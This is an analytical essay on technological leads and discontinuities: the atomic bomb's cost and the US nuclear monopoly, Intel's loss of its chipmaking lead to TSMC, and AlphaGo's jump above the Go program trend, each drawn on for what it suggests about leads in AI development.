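| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars | $5,600 to $10,500 | $16,800, or $111,000 with development |
| Area destroyed in one raid (Tokyo, Hiroshima) | 15 square miles | Over 4 square miles |
| Deaths in one raid (Tokyo, Hiroshima) | 80,000 to over 100,000 | About 70,000 to 140,000 |

The jump of about 7,000 years in AI Impacts' count of discontinuities is measured in energy per kilogram of explosive. That figure assumes earlier progress was exponential, but a linear trend still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The comparison understates the change because it uses the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive in a conventional bomb.

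Energy per dollar hardly improved, and may have got worse. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early atomic bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with $10,500 for TNT itself and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate, a cheaper explosive. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the atomic figure to $111,000. These numbers are rough. The cost of an additional bomb comes from the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, who told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The conventional prices date from around 1920 and cover only the explosive.

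The cost of delivery probably changed more. A nuclear attack needs one plane where a conventional attack of similar size needs many. Planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried, as Grace (2015) notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, estimated in 1946 that it would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of conventional bombs to do what one plane did at Hiroshima.

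That bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. Conventional bombs weighing a seventh of that could have done the same damage, partly because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on the area near its centre. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy flattens only about 100 times the area. Many small bombs spread their energy more evenly, and incendiaries also use the city's own flammable material as fuel.

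The American air force could already destroy cities in a night. On 9–10 March 1945 more than 330 B-29s dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo, mostly incendiaries, and burned down 15 square miles. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein 2014) puts the deaths at between 80,000 and more than 100,000. Estimates for Hiroshima cluster around 70,000 and 140,000, according to Wellerstein's article on Bunk, a history website. A chart of the record death toll from a single air raid might therefore show little or no jump in August 1945.

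Such a chart would not show how much deadlier the atomic bomb was than firebombing. The Tokyo raid killed at most 7 percent of the people in the area it targeted, while the atomic bomb killed at least a quarter of Hiroshima's people by Wellerstein's figures. He estimates that the same bomb would have killed two to four times as many people in Tokyo as the firebombing did. The Tokyo raid was also unusually deadly for a firebombing. A later raid destroyed 47 percent of Yokohama in under an hour but killed fewer than 5,000 people, partly because people had learned to flee.

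Still, the bomb increased the total destructive capacity of the United States by a smaller proportion than it increased the capacity of one plane. By July 1945 the Allies were dropping 42,700 tons of bombs a month on Japan. Matching the damage at Hiroshima would have taken about 2,100 tons of conventional bombs, so this was equivalent to about 20 atomic bombs a month, far more than the Manhattan Project could make.

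Christiano estimates that the two atomic bombs used in the war cost around $10,000 per death, even with the whole $2 billion included, if each killed about 100,000 people. He gives about the same figure for firebombing, though he is unsure of it. He thinks atomic bombs were ten times cheaper by 1950.

Grace considers whether these costs support the familiar explanation that progress is gradual because people start projects when they first become worthwhile, so the projects are rarely great bargains. The bomb was not a bargain at first, but the explanation fits its history badly. Competition can use up an easy gain only after people know it exists, and a few years earlier even most physicists had thought such a bomb impossible. Governments had not been waiting for the price to fall, and the United States began spending heavily almost as soon as a bomb seemed possible.

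### Four years without a rival

The American monopoly lasted from the Trinity test in July 1945 until 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The official count, which the Department of Energy released in 1993, is lower than the earlier estimates in *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* by NRDC, an environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals. The last column below multiplies the official count by the 2,100 tons of conventional bombs that would have matched Hiroshima.

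| Year | Bombs (official) | Bombs (NRDC estimate) | Conventional tonnage for similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 4,200 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 18,900 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 27,300 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 105,000 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 357,000 |

By this crude measure, the whole 1947 stockpile could do less damage than a month of conventional bombing had done to Japan in the summer of 1945. The 1948 stockpile roughly matched all the bombs the Allies had aimed at Japanese cities. Even the 1949 stockpile equaled only about a quarter of the 1.36 million tons the Allies had dropped on Germany, which fought on until Allied armies occupied it. The comparison leaves out the shock of losing many cities within days, and most Soviet cities would have burned less easily than Hiroshima.

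During those years the Soviet Union was catching up with the help of stolen information. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviets had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, while the United States had none on Soviet soil. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, who passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

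The United States also revealed a good deal publicly. Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, which had been the most important uncertainty for anyone thinking of building one. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that six days later the American government published the Smyth Report, which contained general technical information about the bomb project.

The Soviet Union lacked material and industry. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium for the United States and its partners, and Gordin says this significantly slowed the Soviet project. Stalin's government searched Central Asia for ore, seized industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe, and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project, a workforce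 similar in size to the American one.

American leaders overestimated how long their monopoly would last. In the autumn of 1945, Groves's estimates of how long the Soviets would need ranged from 5 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that another country could build a bomb in about five years. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium and understood the industrial difficulties, but he didn't expect Stalin to commit the whole economy to overcoming them.

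The Soviet test ended the monopoly but left a large gap in capability. The United States had 170 bombs at the time of the test and 299 a year later, while the Soviet Union had barely begun to build a stockpile. Later American advances, such as the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles, followed a similar pattern. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) reports that the Soviet Union eventually matched them all.

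### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the country. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* lists both men, along with Churchill and Groves, among the advocates of preventive war in George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*.

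An American atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have been hard to carry out. In early 1947 the stockpile probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The wartime programme had modified only 46 B-29s for atomic missions, and they were slower than the new jet fighters. At Hiroshima the Japanese had ignored a few high-flying aircraft, but the Soviets would have known what a lone bomber might be carrying. Commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* add that Soviet nuclear sites were scattered and secret, and that the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe.

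Quester puts more weight on politics. He argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubts that a successful attack would have been a lasting solution, because the United States would have had to police the rest of the world indefinitely to keep it from building bombs.

Christiano thinks that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons probably was a decisive strategic advantage and that the United States chose not to press it. He guesses that two years would have been too short, and asks people who know the history better to correct him. One reply to his critics, supported by fairly good evidence, is that the stockpile was small because of American restraint. Spending on the project fell from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946, according to figures that Norris posted under Wellerstein's article, and the Federation of American Scientists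 says the programme languished until the late 1940s. If wartime production had continued, the United States might have reached its 1949 stockpile a year or two earlier.

Bostrom defines a decisive advantage by what it would enable its holder to do, so American restraint does not settle whether the atomic monopoly was decisive. Before 1948, the United States probably had too few bombs to dominate the world. A government determined to do so might have built enough in time, but it would have had to start almost immediately after the war, and Groves's forecasts gave it little reason to hurry.

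### What secrecy protected

Secrecy hid the project from the public better than from the Soviet Union, the main rival, but the leaks did not erase the American lead. AI Impacts notes that the Soviets had spies inside the project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. This is probably because spies could copy designs from Los Alamos, which accounted for only 4 percent of the spending, but the Soviets still had to build their own versions of the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Nobody knows exactly how much espionage sped up the Soviet bomb, so the case is better evidence that a lead can survive leaks than that leaks do little harm.

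This protection would be weaker for a technology that is easy to copy. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* observes that bombs took years to mass-produce, whereas software takes almost no effort to reproduce once written. A thief who copied a finished AI model would get the product as well as the design, though running it on a large scale would still take many chips.

The end of an AI lead could also be harder to notice. American aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and even then some officials did not believe the monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that advanced AI will probably have no equivalent of those filters. A leading developer might then overestimate its lead for years, as Groves did, or a rival might pass it without anyone outside knowing.

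## Changes of leader in chipmaking beneath Moore's law

For half a century, the number of transistors on the largest computer chips doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Between 2007 and 2015, Intel twice introduced a new kind of transistor three or four years before its rivals, but it then lost the lead in manufacturing to the Taiwanese company TSMC. This change of leader is barely visible in the trend, even though the companies competed in an open market and sold products that anyone could examine, unlike the secret atomic bomb project.

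### Fifty years of doubling

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors on it. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years with little increase in cost. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) recounts that Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the company, predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The 1965 prediction was accurate. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* gives his figures as 50 to 60 components in 1965 and 65,000 in 1975, which is about ten doublings in ten years.

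The later record is also regular, as a few well-known chips show.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Years per doubling since the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | |
| Intel 80486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 2.0 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 2.1 |
| Intel Xeon 7500 | 2010 | 2.3 billion | 1.7 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 2.2 |

Over the 49 years, the transistor count doubled every 2.0 years on average. Growth in the 2000s looks fast partly because the Pentium 4 was a desktop chip and the Xeon was a much larger server chip. Intel made the first four chips in its own factories, while TSMC made the A100 for Nvidia. The lead in manufacturing therefore passed from Intel to TSMC between the last two rows, while the transistor count stayed close to its trend.

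This steadiness depends partly on what one counts. Designers can add transistors by shrinking them, but also by making the chip larger or joining several pieces of silicon in one package. Shrinking has slowed. Intel began producing a new generation of smaller transistors every two years from 1999 to 2011, according to dates in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018). The next generation took three years, and the one after that took five.

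### Intel's years in front

Each generation of chips has its own manufacturing process, which engineers name after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Intel's 45 nm process, which went into production in 2007, solved a problem that threatened to stop transistors from shrinking further. In a transistor, a gate switches the current in a channel below it, and a thin layer of insulation separates the two. By the early 2000s this layer was only about five atoms thick, so current leaked through it.

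Intel replaced the usual insulator with one based on hafnium and made the gate from metal. The new insulator has a higher k, a measure of how well the gate's electric field acts through an insulator, so the layer could be thicker and leak less without weakening the gate's control. Intel's main rivals, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries (which had taken over the factories of the chip designer AMD), brought high-k metal gates into volume production around 2011, about four years after Intel.

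By then Intel was introducing another change in its 22 nm process. The channel stands up like a fin, so the gate can surround it on three sides and shut off the current more completely. Intel began making these transistors, called FinFETs, in 2011 and sold chips containing them from April 2012. Samsung followed in early 2015 and TSMC in the middle of that year, about three years behind Intel.

Intel needed both inventions to keep shrinking transistors every two years, because the old designs had stopped working well at smaller sizes. Neither invention raised transistor counts above the trend. A steady curve can therefore depend on a series of difficult breakthroughs, and it does not show how many companies knew how to make them.

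### What went wrong at 10 nanometres

Intel planned to ship its first 10 nm chips in the second half of 2016. In July 2015 it postponed volume production to 2017, as Shilov recounts. It shipped a few chips in early 2018, and that April it moved volume production to 2019.

Intel's main trouble was printing the patterns. Chipmakers project light through a mask to draw features on silicon, and Intel's machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nm, much longer than the features Intel wanted to draw. It therefore had to build up some patterns in several exposures. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said certain features needed as many as six.

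Exposing a layer repeatedly takes time and leaves more defects. If each exposure ruins 1 percent of chips, for example, making ten layers ruins just under 10 percent with one exposure per layer and 45 percent with six. A factory with such losses can make working chips, but they may cost too much to sell.

Intel was also attempting an unusually large step. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* reports that the company aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, while Krzanich put the industry's usual gain at 1.5 to 2 times. Intel had argued that bigger steps would make up for longer waits between them, according to bit-tech's *Intel claims Moore's Law is alive and well*. This was sound if the process arrived on time, since a gain of 2.7 times in three years amounts to doubling every 2.1 years. Spread over five years, the same gain amounts to doubling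 every 3.5 years.

The process combined the difficult printing with several other new features, including cobalt wiring. TOP500's *In Intel's Arduous Journey to 10 nm, Moore's Law Comes Up Short* suggests that complacency also contributed, since Intel had a profitable 14 nm process and little direct competition. Weak competition may explain why Intel was able to wait, but it is a poorer explanation of why the process failed, because Intel kept announcing dates and then missing them.

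TSMC took smaller steps. It introduced its own 10 nm process in 2017 and its 7 nm process, N7, in 2018, both without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In 2019 it began using EUV on a few layers of an improved 7 nm process. EUV light has a short wavelength, 13.5 nm, so one exposure can often replace several. TSMC used EUV more widely in its 5 nm process, N5, which entered volume production in 2020. Intel didn't sell processors made with EUV until late 2023.

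TSMC had passed Intel, which once led by about three years. Intel lost its lead while attempting an unusually big step, which fits Christiano's view that a leader in a competitive field usually advances in small steps. The episode fits less well with the idea that leads in such fields stay small, because Intel's troubles with one process turned its lead into a deficit within five years.

### Comparing the processes

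Process names once corresponded roughly to a length on the chip but are now mostly marketing labels. A better comparison is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Density varies within a chip, so Intel proposed averaging the densities of two common circuits, with a weight of 60 percent for a small logic gate and 40 percent for a larger storage circuit.

Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* calculates this average from two dimensions: g, the distance from one gate to the next, and H, the height of a standard circuit. The logic gate has 4 transistors and is 3g wide, while the storage circuit has about 32 and is 19g wide. The density is then

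0.6 × 4/(3gH) + 0.4 × 32/(19gH) ≈ 1.474/(gH).

For Intel's 10 nm process, the gate pitch g is 54 nm and the cell height H is 272 nm, which gives 100.3 million transistors per square millimetre, close to Intel's own figure of 100.8 million. For TSMC's N7, whose circuits need an extra gate's width, the result is 90.6 million.

| Process | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
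| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 |
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 91 |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 100 |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 138 |
| Samsung 4LPE | 2021 | 136 |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | 231 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 184 or 238 |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 236 or 313 |

Intel's 10 nm process was slightly denser than TSMC's 7 nm process, despite the larger number in its name. TSMC gained its advantage by reaching a similar density a year earlier and then moving on to its 5 nm process, N5, while Intel was still increasing production of 10 nm chips.

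Density estimates for the newest processes vary with the method. The higher figures for N2 and 18A, and the one for SF2, come from the analysis firm TechInsights, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. The lower figures appear in TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025). By either set of estimates, density at TSMC has doubled about every four to six years since N7. Moore's law has slowed a good deal by this measure, although much of the slowdown doesn't show in transistor counts.

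Both methods also put N2 at about 30 percent denser than 18A, equal to nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. But TechInsights thinks 18A may be faster, and PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* reports that the two processes fit the same amount of memory into a given area, so Intel would appear to have caught up if judged by memory density alone.

### Three companies at 2 nanometres

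The latest generation also shows why starting dates are a poor guide to who leads. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, Samsung began production with SF2 around mid-2025, Intel with 18A in November and TSMC with N2 in December. But SF2 may be an older Samsung process under a new name, and Intel started on development lines in Oregon, while TSMC, the last to start, did so in two full-scale factories.

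TSMC has since sold far more to outside customers than Intel has. Its 2 nm chips brought in 8 percent of its revenue from wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A that November without naming the company. Stan (2026) points out in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use an improved version of 18A.

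Yield, the share of chips that work, is harder to compare. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* puts Samsung's at 50 to 60 percent. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put 18A's at 70 percent, but Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, notes that he didn't say which measure of yield he was using. Large chips also fail more often than small ones made by the same process, so a yield figure means little without the chip's size.

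The lead could change again. Intel has committed to volume production of its next process, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). It intends to use High-NA EUV, a newer kind of machine that can draw finer features. TSMC plans to start producing its competing A14 process the same year but not to adopt these machines until 2030 (张, *台积电法说会*). Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that waiting would not disadvantage TSMC because the technology would be more mature and cheaper by then.

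Intel was late to adopt EUV and is trying to be early with the new machines. If they work well, it might pass TSMC. If they cause trouble, it might repeat its experience with 10 nm. Opinions differ widely even about when Intel's 14A process will be ready, and Chang (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, expects a delay of years. When Intel reported its results in October 2026, it named no new outside customer planning to use 14A in high volume, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*. Whether or not Intel succeeds, transistor counts could stay close to their trend as long as one of the companies kept improving.

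### Why the industry stayed on schedule

The leading chipmakers buy much of their equipment from the same suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and it sells them to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. All three bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for its research. Intel took the largest stake, 15 percent, compared with 5 percent for TSMC, but TSMC used EUV in production before Intel did. Because they shared suppliers, the leading chipmakers all had a chance to advance at roughly the same time, though some made better use of it than others.

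The industry also planned its progress together through a technology roadmap, which it published from the 1990s for the United States and from 1998 for the whole world. The roadmap described what chipmakers, equipment suppliers and academic researchers would have to achieve for Moore's law to continue. Moore's law was thus partly self-fulfilling, because suppliers could develop machines in time for the next generation of chips, and chipmakers feared losing business if they fell behind the schedule.

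Chipmakers had a public plan for what each generation of chips should achieve, which makes the Moore's law curve weaker evidence about how technology would progress without coordination. A company that wanted to skip a generation would have found few machines ready for it, while one that fell behind could buy equipment designed for the current generation. AI companies share some suppliers and many published ideas, but they have never had a comparable public plan for their models.

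Customers smoothed the industry-wide trend further by switching manufacturers, which got them better chips on time even though Intel's process was late. When GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018, AMD moved its most advanced processors to TSMC. AMD's share of the server processor market rose from about 1 percent in 2017 to more than a quarter in 2025, mostly at Intel's expense. Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Mac computers with its own designs in 2020, and TSMC made those too.

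Intel planned to reach about 100 million transistors per square millimetre in late 2016 but did not do so in volume until 2019. TSMC reached 91 million in the spring of 2018. As a rough estimate, a delay of about three years at the leading company therefore set back the best available density by only about a year and a half. If Intel had been the only chipmaker, the best density would have stayed at 37.5 million from 2014 to 2019, and the failure would have been obvious on a plot.

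### From more than twenty firms to three

More than 20 companies competed at the leading edge in 2001, according to *Intel slipped—and its future now depends on making everyone else’s chips*, but only three do now. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* lists them as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Most of the others left because staying was too expensive. The cost of a chip factory has historically doubled about every four years and had reached some $14 billion by 2015. A single EUV machine cost more than $120 million in the technology's early years. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* reports that GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese company UMC decided not to compete at the leading edge and survived by making older kinds of chips.

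This complicates the argument from crowded fields, because more money did not bring more competitors. Chipmaking attracted enormous investment, but each new generation also cost more, so the money went to fewer companies. The same could happen in AI if the cost of training a leading model grows faster than the number of companies able to pay it.

An industry with fewer chipmakers is also more likely to be delayed as a whole. Suppose each chipmaker has a one-in-three chance of being late with any given generation, independently of the rest. The best available process is late only if all of them are. The chance of that is about one in 3.5 billion with 20 companies, one in 27 with three, and one in nine with two. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one industry-wide delay would be about 31 percent with three companies and 69 percent with two.

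These numbers are probably too optimistic, because the companies' failures are not independent. A shared supplier keeps rivals close when its machines work, but it can also delay all of them at once. If ASML had been unable to make EUV work, all three companies would have run into trouble together.

On the other hand, a field of 20 weaker companies might have progressed more slowly. Chip History's *Semiconductor Industry Consolidation* argues that mergers and exits contained rising development costs, and that Moore's law would otherwise have ended long ago. This is plausible, since 20 companies probably could not all have recovered the cost of their own leading-edge factories. Consolidation may therefore have kept the average rate of progress up while making a sudden interruption more likely.

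The remaining companies are also very unequal in size. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC 5.4 percent. The earlier formula, which uses the squares of market shares, gives an effective number of only about 1.9 firms. These figures include older kinds of chips and leave out chips Intel makes for itself, so they are only a rough guide to the leading edge.

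Customers could not easily leave TSMC now the way AMD left GlobalFoundries. TSMC's 2 nm factories are so busy that Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). Some of Intel's customers are considering buying shares in the company to secure future production (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). If TSMC failed as Intel did at 10 nm, its rivals might have a process good enough to keep the density curve on schedule, but they would lack the factories to replace most of TSMC's output.

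### What the lead was worth

TSMC made about $23.6 billion in profit on revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 张 reports. Intel's manufacturing division lost $1.9 billion in the same quarter, according to Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026). A density lead of perhaps two years cannot explain the whole difference. TSMC has also spent decades building relationships with outside customers, while Intel's factories were designed mainly to serve Intel. But even a small difference in speed or power consumption can decide which phone or AI chip sells best, so those customers have little reason to accept a worse process.

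The leader's profits help it stay ahead. TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, more than Intel's revenue in most recent years. Each new factory also gives TSMC's engineers more experience with the latest process. Companies that trail have to spend similar amounts on research but spread the cost over fewer chips.

Intel survived falling behind, however. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that it cancelled factories in three countries and then ran short of capacity when demand recovered. By 2026, demand for computing was so strong that customers wanted Intel's server processors as well as the chips TSMC made for Intel's rivals. A large capability gap hurts a trailing company less when the leader can't supply everyone.

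Intel's failure at 10 nm created a strategic problem for the United States as well as a commercial one. While Intel led, much of the production of the most advanced chips was in the United States. Taiwan and South Korea now have most of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nm, according to Yole Group, and North American customers provide 79 percent of TSMC's revenue. A war or blockade around Taiwan could therefore cut American companies off from their most advanced chips.

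The United States responded by supporting both the leader, TSMC, and a follower, Intel. In 2025 the government invested $8.9 billion in Intel and took a 9.9 percent stake, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (권, 2026). TSMC has committed $265 billion to factories in Arizona. These efforts may reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan, but they will take years. TSMC also depends on ASML's machines and American customers, which limits what it could do with its position.

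### How far the comparison with AI goes

A chipmaker that falls behind usually has to build new factories to catch up. Samsung, for example, plans to start work on its second factory in Taylor, Texas, at the end of 2026 and to begin volume production there in 2030. An AI developer that already has enough computers can train a new model in months, or copy a finished one even faster, so leads should be shorter in AI than in chipmaking.

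Intel had more than enough money and factories, and it could buy the same machines as TSMC. It was still years late because it had chosen a difficult design and then had to find out by experiment how to make it work. AI laboratories also depend on practical knowledge that they leave out of their papers, such as how to prepare data or keep a large training run stable. A rival that copies a model gets its abilities but may still not know how to build the next one. Intel's delay is therefore some evidence that a lead in know-how can last several years even when everyone has access to the same equipment.

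AI laboratories share a supplier, TSMC, which makes the main AI chips for both Nvidia and Google. A shortage at TSMC could slow all the laboratories, although one that had secured a large share of the chips in advance could gain on its rivals.

Chipmaking and AI may differ most in how much outsiders can see. TSMC and Intel have to tell customers about a new process years ahead so they can design chips for it. By October 2026, for instance, Intel had nearly finished the design kit for a process due in 2028. A chipmaker also earns little from a new process until it sells chips, which analysts can cut open and measure. An AI developer can keep its best model to itself, so rivals might have far less warning of a change of leader than Intel had before TSMC overtook it.

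## AlphaGo and the rating trend of Go programs

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a professional at the board game Go, a feat some experts had expected to take another ten years. AlphaGo raised the frontier for Go programs, whereas the change of leaders in chipmaking had little effect on that industry's frontier trend. The size of the jump depends on whether one compares AlphaGo with the previous year's programs or with what their developers might have built with as many chips and researchers.

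### Go programs before October 2015

An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. Only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, which is 76 percent for a 200-point lead and 91 percent for a 400-point lead.

Go players also use grades, which run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu and then up through the amateur dan grades. One grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates one grade with about 230 Elo points.

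The first Go program dates from 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to climb from beginner level to superhuman play. A chess program can look many moves ahead and score the positions it reaches with a formula, but Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position. Faster processors therefore did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

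Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006, removed the need for such a formula. The program plays thousands of games from the current position to the end, partly at random, and counts how often each move leads to a win. As it continues, it plays more games from the moves that have done well. Faster hardware lets the program play more of these games, so programmers could finally make use of it. Doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, though less at high levels.

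GnuGo, which uses older search methods, rates 431 in DeepMind's tests and reached 5 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. The 2015 version of Crazy Stone, a leading program with tree search, rates 1,929 and reached 6 dan. If that improvement took the nine years from 2006 to 2015, it averaged 166 points a year. Christiano uses about 200, or roughly one stone a year since 1980. Progress was steady on average but uneven from year to year. In one contest against young human players, the handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it did not fall for three years.

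### Policy and value networks

DeepMind combined tree search with two neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The policy network suggests moves. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier network. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against older versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved copy played against itself.

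During a search, AlphaGo repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to

P/(1 + N),

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore begins with moves an expert might play and shifts towards those that turn out well. At each new position it reaches, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

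Go programmers had tried versions of most of these parts before, and DeepMind tested the parts separately. With playouts but neither network, AlphaGo rated 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Adding the policy network raised its rating to 2,416, and then adding the value network raised it to 2,890. AlphaGo could therefore have had about half of its lead over Crazy Stone without the value network. Other programmers had also begun to use neural networks in late 2014. Facebook's Darkforest reached 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

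### Results and hardware

AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A version spread over many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games from 5 to 9 October 2015, although Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which allowed less thinking time. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

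*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) gives ratings for that version and two later ones, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself. The last column below converts each version's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at 200 points a year.

| Program | Hardware while playing | Elo | Years of earlier progress above Crazy Stone |
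|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 | |
| Crazy Stone (2015) | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo, one machine (2015) | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui (October 2015) | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol (March 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 9.1 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 14.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 16.3 |

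CPUs are ordinary processors. GPUs are graphics chips that also run neural networks quickly, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result in January 2016, Yudkowsky called it a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence that a new algorithm can produce a sudden jump in ability. The "decade" came from DeepMind's paper, which was describing people's expectations, and these varied. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among the pessimists. But the AI researcher Michael Bowling had guessed five years at most, and in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years.

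Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon after the announcement that much of the jump came from hardware and effort. Individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) also points out that AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than its predecessors. The earlier results came from very different machines, and at one event in November 2014 programs ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info. Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance, but he was unsure whether it was ahead at all after allowing for differences in hardware and effort.

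Christiano made a similar case in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. By his account, Go programs reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui almost four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger, with about one stone coming from extra hardware. That is close to the old trend of a stone a year. The table shows a bigger jump because it starts from 2015, after a slow period in which programs had gained only another grade or two.

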